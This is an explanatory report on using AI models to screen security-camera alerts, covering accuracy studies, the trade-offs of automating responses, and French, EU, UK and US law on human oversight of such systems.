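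Results also vary widely between models. *VESSI* (Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2026) compared four models' answers with human labels for 5,909 frames from surveillance videos of crimes. The most selective model flagged 25 percent of the frames that showed the crime and 6 percent of those that did not. The least selective flagged 95 percent and 82 percent. Scoring by frame is a strict test, because an operator needs only one good frame to notice a robbery, and the most selective model flagged something in 67 percent of the videos. But as a second filter, the least selective model would remove few false alerts, and the most selective might dismiss many real ones.

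The best video result comes from much easier material. Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke (2026), in *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?*, asked whether a security operator would need to look at each of 799 clips. A single model that took in both picture and sound reached an F1 score of 0.97, compared with Yao's best of 0.64. F1 combines precision and detection rate, and 1 is perfect. Most of the clips came from films and online videos, and more than 60 percent showed violence. Film directors want the audience to notice a fight, so it is easier to detect than an abandoned rucksack at the edge of a station camera's picture.

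Mokhtari and colleagues also found that an agent using tools to explore the evidence scored about 0.03 lower than the same language model reading all of the evidence in one pass. On some violent clips, the agent stopped before opening the part that contained the incident. More steps gave it more chances to overlook something, so buyers have reason to test the complete agent rather than rely on the underlying model's results.

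A system trained for one site did well in daily use. In *MonitorVLM-v2*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran it for four months on ten cameras in an underground mine to detect breaches of safety rules, such as a missing helmet. The system found 89 confirmed violations, while the mine's inspectors found 32. Part of that lead comes from longer hours, since the system ran 24 hours a day and the inspectors covered only 18. Still, the system found 64 violations that the inspectors did not, and the inspectors found 7 that the system did not.

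The inspectors' list also provides an independent estimate of the system's detection rate, which was 78 percent (25 of 32 violations). That is respectable for real cameras in poor light, but a person confirmed every prediction in this mine, so the trial does not show what would have happened if the software had closed alerts itself.

### Delay and cost

A model can check an alert very quickly. In NVIDIA's own tests, reported in *Alert Verification Performance*, an alert took an average of 0.7 seconds from start to finish with a light detector on one camera. With a detector that can look for objects described in words, the average was 7.6 seconds, and one alert in a hundred took about 58 seconds. The model answered within a second in nine out of ten cases in both set-ups, so the detector and the rules caused most of the longer delay.

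On 20 cameras with a larger model, the average response time rose from 0.75 seconds for a one-word verdict to almost 20 seconds for a short description. A control room could use the verdict to sort the alert immediately and add the description while the operator is opening the video.

Running a large model on all the video takes a lot of computing, which is the main technical argument for putting a lighter filter in front of it. When abnormal frames made up 1 percent of a test set, *Cerberus* needed 0.69 hours of computing, compared with 14.63 hours for its large model alone. Its accuracy score was only slightly lower, at 82.7 compared with 84.2, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. But with its standard settings, the whole system found only 48 percent of abnormal frames on one set of videos and 41 percent on another. The first filter was set to keep at least 95 percent of them,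 so the later stage must have lost about half of those that reached it.

Claims about saved time need the same care. Cavasin and colleagues report that their most selective model cut review time by more than 85 percent, but they compared the model's computing time with the length of the videos and did not time anyone reviewing the flagged frames. On the software review site G2, Ambient.ai claims that its system reduces false positives by over 90 percent and lets teams resolve more than 80 percent of alerts in under a minute. Neither claim includes the share of real events that the system dismisses.

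### From ranking alerts to calling the police

Once software can judge alerts, a manager has to decide which actions it may take in response. The table lists these actions from mildest to most drastic.

| What the software does alone | What a person still decides | Whether anyone can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks alerts | Whether each alert is real, and how to respond | Yes, if somebody reaches the bottom of the list in time |
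| Closes alerts | The rules for closing, and what to do about the remaining alerts | Only if somebody reviews the closed alert before the bag or its owner is gone |
| Plays a warning by loudspeaker | Whether to send staff or correct the announcement | No, but a second announcement can limit the harm |
| Locks doors | When to unlock them, and whom to let through | The doors reopen, but people may have lost their way out at the worst moment |
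| Calls the police | Whether to call back and cancel; the police decide how to respond | Only until officers act on the report |

Ranking keeps every alert on the list, but a low rank can have the same effect as closing the alert. An operator with one hour a day can open only 40 of the 159 alerts at setting A, so the 119 ranked lowest go unopened. Ranking is still better than no order if real alerts tend to rank near the top.

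A loudspeaker message asking an owner to return to a bag does little harm if it is wrong, so it is a reasonable first task for automation. At setting A, though, the control room would play 150 needless messages a day, and passengers would soon stop listening. Some companies still have a person speak to intruders. Intel Capital's *Deep Sentinel Secures $15 Million in Series B Funding* describes a service in which software detects suspicious activity, but live guards speak to the person over two-way audio and call the police if necessary.

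Locking doors and calling the police are hard to undo, but delaying either could lead to deaths. If a man with a rifle is walking towards a school, the response should not wait for an operator who is away from the desk. However, if the software has mistaken an umbrella for a rifle, armed officers may arrive before anybody corrects the report. At Kenwood High School, reviewers cancelled the alert within two minutes, but police still came 17 minutes later. Calling the police automatically would have saved those two minutes and skipped the human review, which was the only step that caught the error.

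For weapon alerts, it is usually better to have enough reviewers to check each one, since Omnilert claims that a reviewer needs under ten seconds. Locking an outer door during the review may be justified if people inside can still get out, because it gains time without committing anyone to the next step.

Giving the operator time to cancel an automated response keeps a person in control only if the operator can check the alert in that time. If checking a bag takes 90 seconds and the system acts after 30, the operator will usually still be rewinding the video when the announcement plays. The documentation may describe such a system as having a human on the loop, but the operator usually can't decide in time to stop it.

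### Closing an alert is a decision

When software closes an alert about a bag, nobody will come to look at the bag. This is harder to notice than a call to the police, because nothing changes in the control room and no guard or passenger learns that there was an alert.

When software dismisses an alert, a person has made that decision in advance, often without thinking of it as a decision. Bosch (2023) describes an alarm-checking service that at first leaves each rejected alarm on the operator's list. After an evaluation period, the customer can change a setting so that rejected alarms go straight to the event history. The software then dismisses every alarm below a certain confidence score. Bosch keeps the alarms for 30 days so that somebody can check them later, but that check could come too late if the alarm was for a dangerous bag.

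Bosch says its default settings aim to keep wrong rejections below 0.5 percent of alarms. The vendor's figure looks small because it is a share of all alarms, most of which are false. The invented control room gets 159 alerts a day, 9 of them real, so 0.5 percent is about 0.8 alerts a day. If all of these were real, the filter would be closing almost 9 percent of the real alerts. A buyer should ask what share of real alerts the software closes.

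Programmers also have to choose what happens when the model gives an unclear answer or none. If the service has not responded within ten seconds, Bosch shows the operator the alarm as "unverified". VESSI raised no alert when the answer was unclear, and with one wording of the question, one of the models answered "uncertain" for 80 percent of the frames. Sending unclear cases to a person is safer, although a service that often times out will then send the operator most of the alarms it was meant to screen.

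A supervisor can ask an operator why they dismissed an alert. When software dismisses one, the record should contain the clip, the model's answer and confidence, and the version of the instruction and settings in use at the time. Without this record, a reviewer can't tell whether the model missed a bag or a technician had changed the threshold the day before.

The model's written explanation is useful for this, but it does not prove how the system reached its verdict. Mokhtari and colleagues had a model cite the observations behind its answer, then hid those observations and asked again. The answer changed in 49 percent of cases, compared with 0.6 percent when they hid random observations. The cited observations therefore mattered far more than random ones, but in about half the cases the model reached the same answer without them.

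### Whether a person should check every alert

ASIS International (2025), an association of security professionals, says the usual case for automation is that machines work consistently around the clock, cost less in the long run and respond faster. For alerts, the most important advantage may be that machines don't tire. Requiring a person to look at every alert doesn't protect anyone if there is no time to look, as at the Cannes film festival, where officers left almost a third of the alerts unhandled.

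Removing false alerts may also counter the low-prevalence effect. With the good second filter, 36 percent of the alerts that reach the operator are real, up from 5.7 percent. An operator with 24 alerts a day can spend several minutes on a difficult one.

The main reason to have a person check every alert is the errors described above. Staff don't notice the software's wrong dismissals in daily work, and a fault in the model can repeat the same mistake on every camera at once. An operator also knows things that are not in the clip, such as which cleaner always leaves a trolley by platform 3. Bosch says its service can recognise a person but cannot tell a visitor from an intruder, and leaves that to the operator.

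The second filter's "confirmed" label may also bias the operator, as a box around a suspected bag might, so the two filters and the operator together are less reliable than three independent checks would be.

Better detection does not necessarily reduce staffing. ECAM, an American company that sells camera monitoring by people and software, quotes its chief technology officer, Alex Vourkoutiotis, as saying that customers' operator numbers "would typically need to increase" because agents find so much more to check. ECAM profits if customers believe this and hire it to do the checking, but the argument is plausible.

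In the invented control room, the good second filter cuts checking time from four hours to 35 minutes. A manager could respond by screening almost seven times as many cameras, which would bring checking time back to four hours. If the new cameras are as busy as the old ones, the software would then find about 58 real events a day instead of 9. Guards would have to go and look at many of those bags, so the need for guards would grow more than sixfold even though the number of operators stayed the same.

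### Review by severity and by sample

A control room can let software close only some kinds of alert, as a compromise between having operators check every alert and relying entirely on the filter. The obvious way to choose which kinds is by severity. Software might close alerts about litter by itself, while every alert about a weapon or a person on the tracks goes to an operator.

A forgotten gym bag and a bomb trigger the same unattended-bag alert. The model cannot see inside a bag, so it would be risky to let it close an alert because it considers the bag harmless. A safer rule is to let it close an alert only when it identifies a specific cause that is not a bag, such as a bench, a puddle or a seated passenger. Such causes produced a large part of the false alerts in France, so even this narrow rule could save much of the work. If the model sees a bag, or finds nothing that explains the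 alert, a person checks it.

The model's confidence can provide a second limit. In the computer-security test, the researchers added a rule that let the model close an alert only if it was at least 90 percent confident and rated the risk below a set level. For one model, the rule kept open the alerts for 6 of the 17 attacks it had previously dismissed, but added 4.6 false alerts a day. That is a good trade, but the model still dismissed the other 11 attacks because it was confident and wrong.

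In Wu and colleagues' mine system, a person decides every case, even when the model is confident. If the model is fairly certain, a person confirms or rejects its answer. If it is uncertain, an expert chooses among its three best guesses. The model's first answer was right for 602 of 862 test clips, and choosing among three guesses recovered another 247. This saves less labour than closing cases automatically, but it focuses the experts' time on cases where the model is uncertain.

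People should review a sample of the alerts the software closes. With the good second filter at setting A, the software closes about 135 false alerts a day and one real alert every two days. Checking a random tenth of these takes about 20 minutes a day and would find a wrongly closed event about once every three weeks. That is too slow to catch a serious fault after an update, so the control room should check every closed alert for the first few days after any change, which takes about three and a half hours a day.

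Checking even a small sample of the clips that raised no alarm can show why the software misses events. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026) describes software that reports when somebody covers or blinds a camera. The researchers checked 69 of 4,081 clips that had raised no alarm and found two missed events. In both, something had covered the lens at close range, but one of the software's rules excluded that kind of obstruction. Loosening the rule would catch more of these events but might also cause false alarms when the light changes.

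For bags, staff can combine such samples with staged tests of the whole chain, in which they leave a bag on the platform and check whether an alert reaches the operator. Separate tests would show 90 percent for the detector and 95 percent for the second filter, and each supplier could say that its product had passed, but neither test would show whether an alert gets through both stages to the operator.

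## What the law requires of the human decision

French law allows screening software only to raise alerts and requires a person to do the rest. The EU's AI Act, European data protection law, and British and American rules also require human involvement in some automated decisions, but they apply under different conditions, and several probably don't cover a bag detector.

### The French rule

Article 10 of the *Loi no 2023-380 du 19 mai 2023* (2023), the law behind the Olympic trials, allows the software only to draw attention to the events on its list. The software may produce no other result, cannot by itself be the basis for an individual decision or a prosecution, and must stay permanently under the control of the people who operate it. An Assemblée nationale amendment on shoplifting later copied this wording.

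The words "no other result" rule out a door that locks itself, and probably also an automatic announcement asking a bag's owner to come back. It is less clear whether they rule out a second filter that closes alerts. Closing an alert about a suitcase decides nothing about any individual. The words also restrict only what the software may do with an event it has flagged, not which events it may leave out, so a supplier could argue that the detector and the filter are one system that raises fewer alerts.

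Before the law took effect, more than sixty members of parliament referred it to the Conseil constitutionnel, the court that decides whether French laws are constitutional. They argued, among other things, that letting algorithms process the pictures without human intervention threatened people's safety and dignity, that the criteria did not exclude discrimination, and that the software could not detect some events without biometric data. The court rejected these arguments in decision 2023-850 DC of 17 May 2023.

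Its reasoning began with privacy. The software does not change how cameras collect pictures, but by analysing them systematically it greatly increases the amount and precision of the information that can come out of them. Parliament could therefore allow it only with special safeguards, and the Conseil went through the ones in Article 10:

- **Purpose:** the software may protect only events that face a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. A risk to property is not enough.
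- **Permission:** the prefect, the state's representative in each département, must give reasons for each permit and define the area and duration. A judge can suspend the permit.
- **Data:** the software may not use facial recognition or other biometric identification, or link its results automatically to other databases.
- **Human control:** the software only raises alerts, and it must include human-control measures and a risk-management system to prevent and correct bias and misuse for as long as it runs.

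The Conseil concluded that people would keep control of the software's development, use and later changes. Article 10 said that the prefect "may" end a permit once the reasons for it no longer exist, but the Conseil added a binding interpretation that the prefect must then end it immediately.

The Conseil reviewed the text of the law a year before anyone used the software under it. It could check that the law demanded human control, but it had no evidence on whether an operator with a queue of alerts could exercise that control. It left room to examine the system again if parliament wanted to make it permanent. Parliament would first have to weigh the intrusion on privacy against the system's effectiveness.

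### Operators, training and logs

Article 10 originally named the services that could act on alerts, from the national police to the security staff of SNCF and RATP. It left the authorisation and training of the people who see the alerts to a decree, which the government issued on 28 August 2023. According to an Assemblée nationale table of implementing measures, the decree also had to designate an authority to certify the software and come with an impact assessment setting out the expected benefits, the risks and the measures to reduce them.

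Users must keep a log of what followed each alert and who had access to the alerts. A later Assemblée nationale proposal for shops modelled its training and record-keeping requirements on Article 10.

If a suitcase turns out to be dangerous, an investigator can use such a log to find out whether the software flagged it and what the control room did next. But a record of the outcome does not show how carefully the operator checked the alert.

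### From the Olympics to 2030

The trial legally ended on 31 March 2025. Parliament had tried to extend it through a law on transport security, but the Conseil struck down the extension on 24 April 2025. La Quadrature du Net (2025) explained in a brief on another law that the Conseil found no direct or indirect link between the extension and the original bill. The objection was procedural, so parliament remained free to try again.

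Parliament revived the trial until the end of 2027 in the law of 20 March 2026 on the 2030 Winter Olympics. The rapporteur for the bill's security provisions told a committee of the Assemblée nationale that the evaluations of the first trial had not allowed definitive conclusions.

Four months later, parliament changed the rules again in RIPOST, a broad public-order law. In June, *Amendement n°CL318* by Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues (2026) proposed deleting the extension, citing the evaluation of the Olympic trial, and the committee agreed. The government restored it in July with the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 907* (2026). On 14 August, in decision 2026-915 DC, the Conseil upheld most of the law, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). It struck out several provisions, including one on police pseudonyms because its scope was too vague, as Boursorama's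 *Tous les policiers et gendarmes sous pseudonyme?* (2026) reported. The screening provisions remained, as Article 50.

The trial now runs until 31 December 2030. The final version that a joint committee of both chambers agreed, printed in the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mardi 21 juillet 2026* (2026), sets these limits on permits:

| Where the cameras are | Longest permit |
|---|---|
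| Places hosting events at particular risk, their surroundings, and the public transport that serves them | One month, renewable |
| Buildings and public places on a list drawn up by the interior minister, if the risk is permanent | As long as the permit for the cameras themselves |
| Places on the same list, if the risk comes from exceptional circumstances | As long as the circumstances should last, up to three months at a time, renewable |
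| Cameras on drones and other aircraft | As long as the permit for the aircraft cameras |

For unattended bags, the minister's list of sites permanently at risk matters most. Under the 2023 rules, a station qualified only because it served an event. If the minister now lists a large station, SNCF could screen its cameras on days with no event, without monthly renewals. That would also test SNCF's claim that an ordinary period would produce many more interventions than the Olympics did. The list was still unknown in September 2026.

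The events no longer have to be sporting, recreational or cultural, and the government gave an international summit as an example. The new version also replaces the list of services that can act on alerts with "the competent security services". This makes it harder to tell from the statute who may receive an alert, and makes the decree more important. The prefect must now suspend a permit as soon as the conditions for it no longer hold, a change that favours the public and brings the statute close to what the Conseil had required in 2023.

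The joint committee's version does not change the paragraph on human control. Parliament wrote that paragraph in 2023 for renewable permits of up to a month, each tied to a particular event. It will therefore apply to the software that screens a listed station every day until 2030.

### Article 14 of the AI Act, clause by clause

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to risk, and Article 14 sets the rules for human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Article 14 places the main duty on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The control room that uses the system is the deployer.

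Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, the aim of this oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in normal use and under misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Accepting every alert because forty more are waiting would be a foreseeable misuse.

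Under paragraph 3, oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it is used. The provider can build measures into the product, such as a button that pauses a camera, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a second check before anyone closes a platform.

Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable the overseers to do, as far as this is appropriate and proportionate:

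| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | What this would mean for a bag alert |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Know that the software confuses benches with bags, and find out when a camera has stopped screening |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Know that people tend to accept a machine's answer when the picture is unclear |
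| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Find out what set off the alert, and what a score of 0.7 means |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output | Dismiss the alert without a manager's permission |
| (e) | Intervene or stop the system safely | Switch off screening on a camera without losing the live picture |

Clause (c) bears on the disagreement between SNCF and RATP over marking the cause of an alert. It doesn't require a box on the picture, but if operators have to search for the object that triggered the alert, the provider would have trouble showing that they can interpret the output correctly. Clause (b) offers limited protection against automation bias because it requires only awareness of the bias, and Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions do not prevent it.

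Paragraph 4 does not mention events that the software failed to flag, which leave the operator no output to reverse. Article 15 of the Act deals with that problem by requiring high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and providers to state that level in the instructions.

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which is recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have verified it separately. National or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work where they consider a second check disproportionate, so the exception covers many of the most likely users.

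The word "separately" matters because a second check catches more errors when it is independent. If each checker wrongly accepts one false match in ten, two independent checkers would let through one in a hundred. If the second checker simply agrees after seeing a colleague's approval, the figure stays at one in ten. Hua and colleagues' experiment suggests that the real figure would fall somewhere in between even when checkers work apart, because the same poor pictures lead different people to rely on the software.

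Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. In the French context, the oversight duty means deployers must both train operators and give them time.

### Is a bag detector high-risk?

A system can become high-risk under the Act in two ways. It can be a safety component of a product that already needs outside certification under EU product law, such as a lift or a medical device, or it can have a use listed in Annex III.

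Annex III does not mention unattended objects, and the closest entries do not fit well. The biometrics entry covers remote identification, sorting people by sensitive characteristics, and emotion recognition. Software that measures how long a suitcase has stood still does none of these. The critical infrastructure entry covers safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not railways. The Act's list of product laws includes EU rules on rail equipment, but in a part to which Article 14 does not apply directly. The law enforcement entry covers uses such as assessing whether somebody is likely to offend or profiling people during an investigation, but an alert about a bag does not evaluate a person.

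A detector limited to unattended objects is therefore most likely not high-risk, in which case its supplier has no duties under Article 14. The same applies to detectors for falls, crowding and fire. On the face of the list, a gun detector is not high-risk either, although a false alert from one can bring armed police to a school. The list is based on the kind of task and the sector rather than the harm that one wrong alert could do.

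Small additions to the software can change what the law requires. If it also searched for the owner by matching faces, it would be a remote biometric identification system, and the two-person check would be required unless the exception applied. Software that follows somebody by coat, build and height, as in the Prevent PCP project, is harder to classify. The Act defines biometric identification as establishing who a person is by comparison with a database, and a system that only picks out the same figure on the next camera may never establish who that person is. A supplier would argue that it doesn't identify anybody, while opponents such as La Quadrature du Net regard this kind of tracking as biometric surveillance. Police software that scored how suspiciously the owner was behaving could fall under the law enforcement entry.

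The Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025, including the ban, with exceptions, on live facial recognition by police in public places. The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Until the Annex III duties apply, Article 14 is more a guide to good design than a rule that anyone can enforce against a control room.

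### When approval by a person still counts as automated

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, whether or not a use is listed as high-risk. It covers personal data, which includes recognisable people on video. It can still apply when a system looks for objects. CNIL's *Caméras « augmentées » sur la voie publique* (2024) counts software that detects shapes or objects, as well as software that analyses movement, among "augmented" cameras.

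Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws with suitable safeguards. A separate 2016 directive covers police work, and its Article 11 contains a similar rule.

The rule therefore applies only to a decision about a person that has a serious effect and is made without real human involvement. Most bag alerts fall outside it because they do not lead to a decision about a person. A cordon inconveniences thousands of passengers, but it is not a decision about any of them. The rule becomes relevant when an alert leads to action against a particular person, for example when guards stop the supposed owner, the railway fines a passenger for leaving luggage, or staff remove a homeless man whom the software has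 mistaken for an object.

In its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU explained how much human involvement is enough. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that people will repay their debts and sells the score to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA replied that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision. The German court that referred the case observed that a poor score almost always led the bank to refuse a consumer loan.

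The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, there would be a gap in legal protection, because SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing, and the bank that made the decision could not explain how the score was produced.

Under the ruling, a control-room guard's click on "confirm" does not by itself establish that a human made the decision. If a monitoring company sends alerts about intruders and the station's guards detain whoever is in the picture, a court could treat the alert as the decision and find that the company made it. The ruling concerned lending, and no court has to extend it to security video, but the gap that worried the Court would exist here too, because the guard could not explain the alert and the company could say that it had detained nobody.

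European data protection authorities had already adopted guidelines under which a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. An operator who sees a single picture and cannot access the recording would struggle to meet the last condition.

A high rate of agreement between operators and the software does not by itself show routine approval. Suppose an operator confirms 98 of 100 alerts about people in a closed area. If 98 of the alerts were correct, a careful operator would also have confirmed 98. If only 60 were correct, the operator must have confirmed at least 38 of the 40 false ones, and the human check did almost nothing. A regulator therefore needs to know the software's precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, as well as the rate of agreement.

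By this test, RATP's operators were far from routinely approving alerts, since they passed on only 14 of 2,085 during the Olympics. The more likely failure there is routine dismissal, and Article 22 does not protect against it. The article protects a person whom the guards stop, but passengers near a dangerous bag that an operator has dismissed have no decision to contest.

### Britain and the United States

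The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since loosened Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The Act does not define the term further, but it lets ministers specify by regulation which cases do and do not count.

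Failing the test now has milder consequences in Britain. An organisation may generally let a machine make significant decisions, unless the decisions rely on sensitive data such as biometrics used to identify people. It must tell the people affected, let them make their case, and give them a way to contest the decision and obtain human intervention. The EU rule starts by prohibiting such decisions, while the British rule mostly provides a remedy afterwards. A right to human intervention a week later is worth much less to someone whom guards have already removed from a station than to someone refused a loan.

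British police have a further exception. They can act on an automated decision without first offering those safeguards where public security or an investigation requires it, as long as a person reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. This exception could cover an automatic call to armed officers about a suspected gun, with a person reviewing the decision after the officers respond.

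In the United States, no federal statute sets a general rule. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them, train the people who operate them, and provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe. They must also give affected people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, and must stop using any high-impact system that does not meet the requirements unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver.

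"Principal basis" resembles the Court's "draws strongly", but a human check has a different effect under each rule. In Europe and Britain, real human involvement exempts a decision from the rule. Under the memorandum, a system can be high-impact whether or not a person makes the final decision, so an agency cannot avoid the duties just by adding an operator. The memorandum's approach is sounder because it requires the agency to test the software and train the operator even where the operator is supposed to catch the errors.

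The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so it does not apply to a city's transport authority, a shopping centre or Baltimore County's schools. It would cover a detector that a federal department used to guard its own buildings, if the alerts were the main basis for stopping people.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | What triggers the duty | What the person must be able to do | What proof remains | Who inspects |
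|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Article 10 | Use of the software under the trial | Control the software and decide on every response | Log of what followed alerts and who had access | The prefect and CNIL |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk system (from December 2027 for listed uses) | Understand, interpret, override and stop it; two separate checks for biometric matches | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | National market surveillance authorities |
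| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with a serious effect on a person | Change the decision after considering all the data | No set log, but the organisation must be able to show that it complies | Data protection authorities and courts |
| UK, 2025 Act | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Intervene and reconsider when the person affected asks | As under the GDPR, with extra logging rules for police | The data protection regulator and courts |
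| US, M-25-21 | Federal AI that is a principal basis for a significant decision | Oversee and intervene, with suitable training | Impact assessment and public inventory of AI uses | The agency itself, which reports to the White House budget office |

Of the five rules, only the French one clearly applies to every alert from an ordinary bag detector in a station. It is also the only one whose log would show how many alerts an operator dismissed. None of the five requires a control room to measure how many real events its operators dismiss, or requires staged tests with bags on a platform.

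### A formal duty?

Critics of the French system argue that requiring human control achieves little unless someone verifies it. In *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), the association La Quadrature du Net asks which companies will supply the software until 2030, who will check them, and whether the Comité d'évaluation, which had doubted the benefits of the first trial, will continue. It calls the successive extensions a strategy of small steps and objects that three-month permits, renewable for as long as the threat lasts, could become almost permanent. The joint committee's version is looser still for places under permanent risk, where permits need not be renewed every three months.

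The association had already made the constitutional case in a joint brief with four others, La Quadrature du Net (2023), which asked the Conseil to strike down Article 10 and began with a technical explanation of how such software works. Opponents in the Assemblée nationale have objected that algorithms nobody has audited properly can lead the authorities to treat people differently without any legal basis. In the trials, for example, the software mistook people who stayed in one place for objects, and many of these people were homeless.

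The government replies that the purposes are still strictly to prevent terrorism and serious harm to people. It says the wider scope will give the final evaluation better evidence because it covers more varied places and more days. Two senators who had reviewed the 2023 law, Françoise Dumont and Marie-Pierre de La Gontrie, suggested the change. On human control, the authorities can cite the Conseil's finding that people stay in charge throughout.

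Both sides have a point, because they are discussing different things. Even if nobody inspects how operators work, the duty forbids suppliers to connect alerts directly to doors or police dispatch, and it makes a named service, rather than a program, responsible for each intervention. But a control room can comply while its operators dismiss every alert without looking at it. Further months of use will not show whether this happens unless the evaluation tests the operators as well as the software, which the first evaluation did not do.

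### Spot audits

*Who watches the AI watching your street?* (Zorz, October 2026) describes a proposal for checking what happens after the software produces its results. Yusaku Fujii, a professor at Gunma University in Japan, designed it for streets with enough cameras to follow people and vehicles continuously.

Fujii places an independent body, the Recorder, between the city's AI systems and the outside world. Before any result leaves the system, the operator must declare which cameras it came from, what period it covers and what it will be used for. The Recorder checks the declaration against the legal rules, allows or refuses the release, and writes its decision to a ledger that nobody can alter without detection. It has no access to the pictures or the results, so it does not become another surveillance body.

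For the same reason, it cannot verify whether a declaration is true. An operator could claim to be looking for a missing child and use the footage for something else. Fujii therefore adds unannounced audits, in which inspectors compare the declaration with what the operator released. Anyone who lied faces administrative or criminal penalties and public disclosure.

Fujii sets no fixed number of audits. The expected cost of misuse should exceed its expected benefit, which can be written as

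share of releases audited × chance that an audit exposes the misuse × penalty > benefit of the misuse

Suppose misuse is worth €1,000 to an operator, inspectors audit one release in 50, and an audit always exposes misuse. The penalty then has to be above €50,000 to deter misuse. If audits expose only half the cases, it has to be above €100,000. Fewer audits cost less but require harsher penalties, which courts may hesitate to impose on an individual employee.

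Zorz describes gaps in the scheme. A release that bypasses the system leaves no entry in the ledger, the operators could gain influence over the Recorder, and the Recorder will enforce discriminatory rules if a city adopts them. No existing institution does the Recorder's job, though Fujii suggests a judicial body or one between the courts and the administration. It is also unclear whether residents would accept such streets. In an earlier experiment with 11 cameras on streetlight poles, residents gave positive opinions after 2,218 households were notified, but Fujii did not measure whether they changed their behaviour. Positive opinions are insufficient by Fujii's own standard, which treats people who say yes only because they cannot avoid the cameras as resigned to them rather than accepting them.

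The proposal targets dishonest use of results, not careless checking. A dismissed alert never leaves the control room, so the Recorder would have no entry for it. The French log would have one, so an inspector could arrive unannounced, pick dismissed alerts at random and open the recordings. The inspector would have to come soon after the alerts, because French law generally limits the storage of CCTV recordings to a month.

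Checking 300 dismissed alerts at 90 seconds each would take the inspector seven and a half hours. If the inspector found no mistakes, the share of wrong dismissals would be below about 1 percent, by the rule of thumb for tests without a miss. Even that share could be significant because so few alerts matter. RATP's room dismissed 2,071 alerts during the Olympics and passed on 14, and 1 percent of the dismissed alerts is about 21, more than the number passed on.
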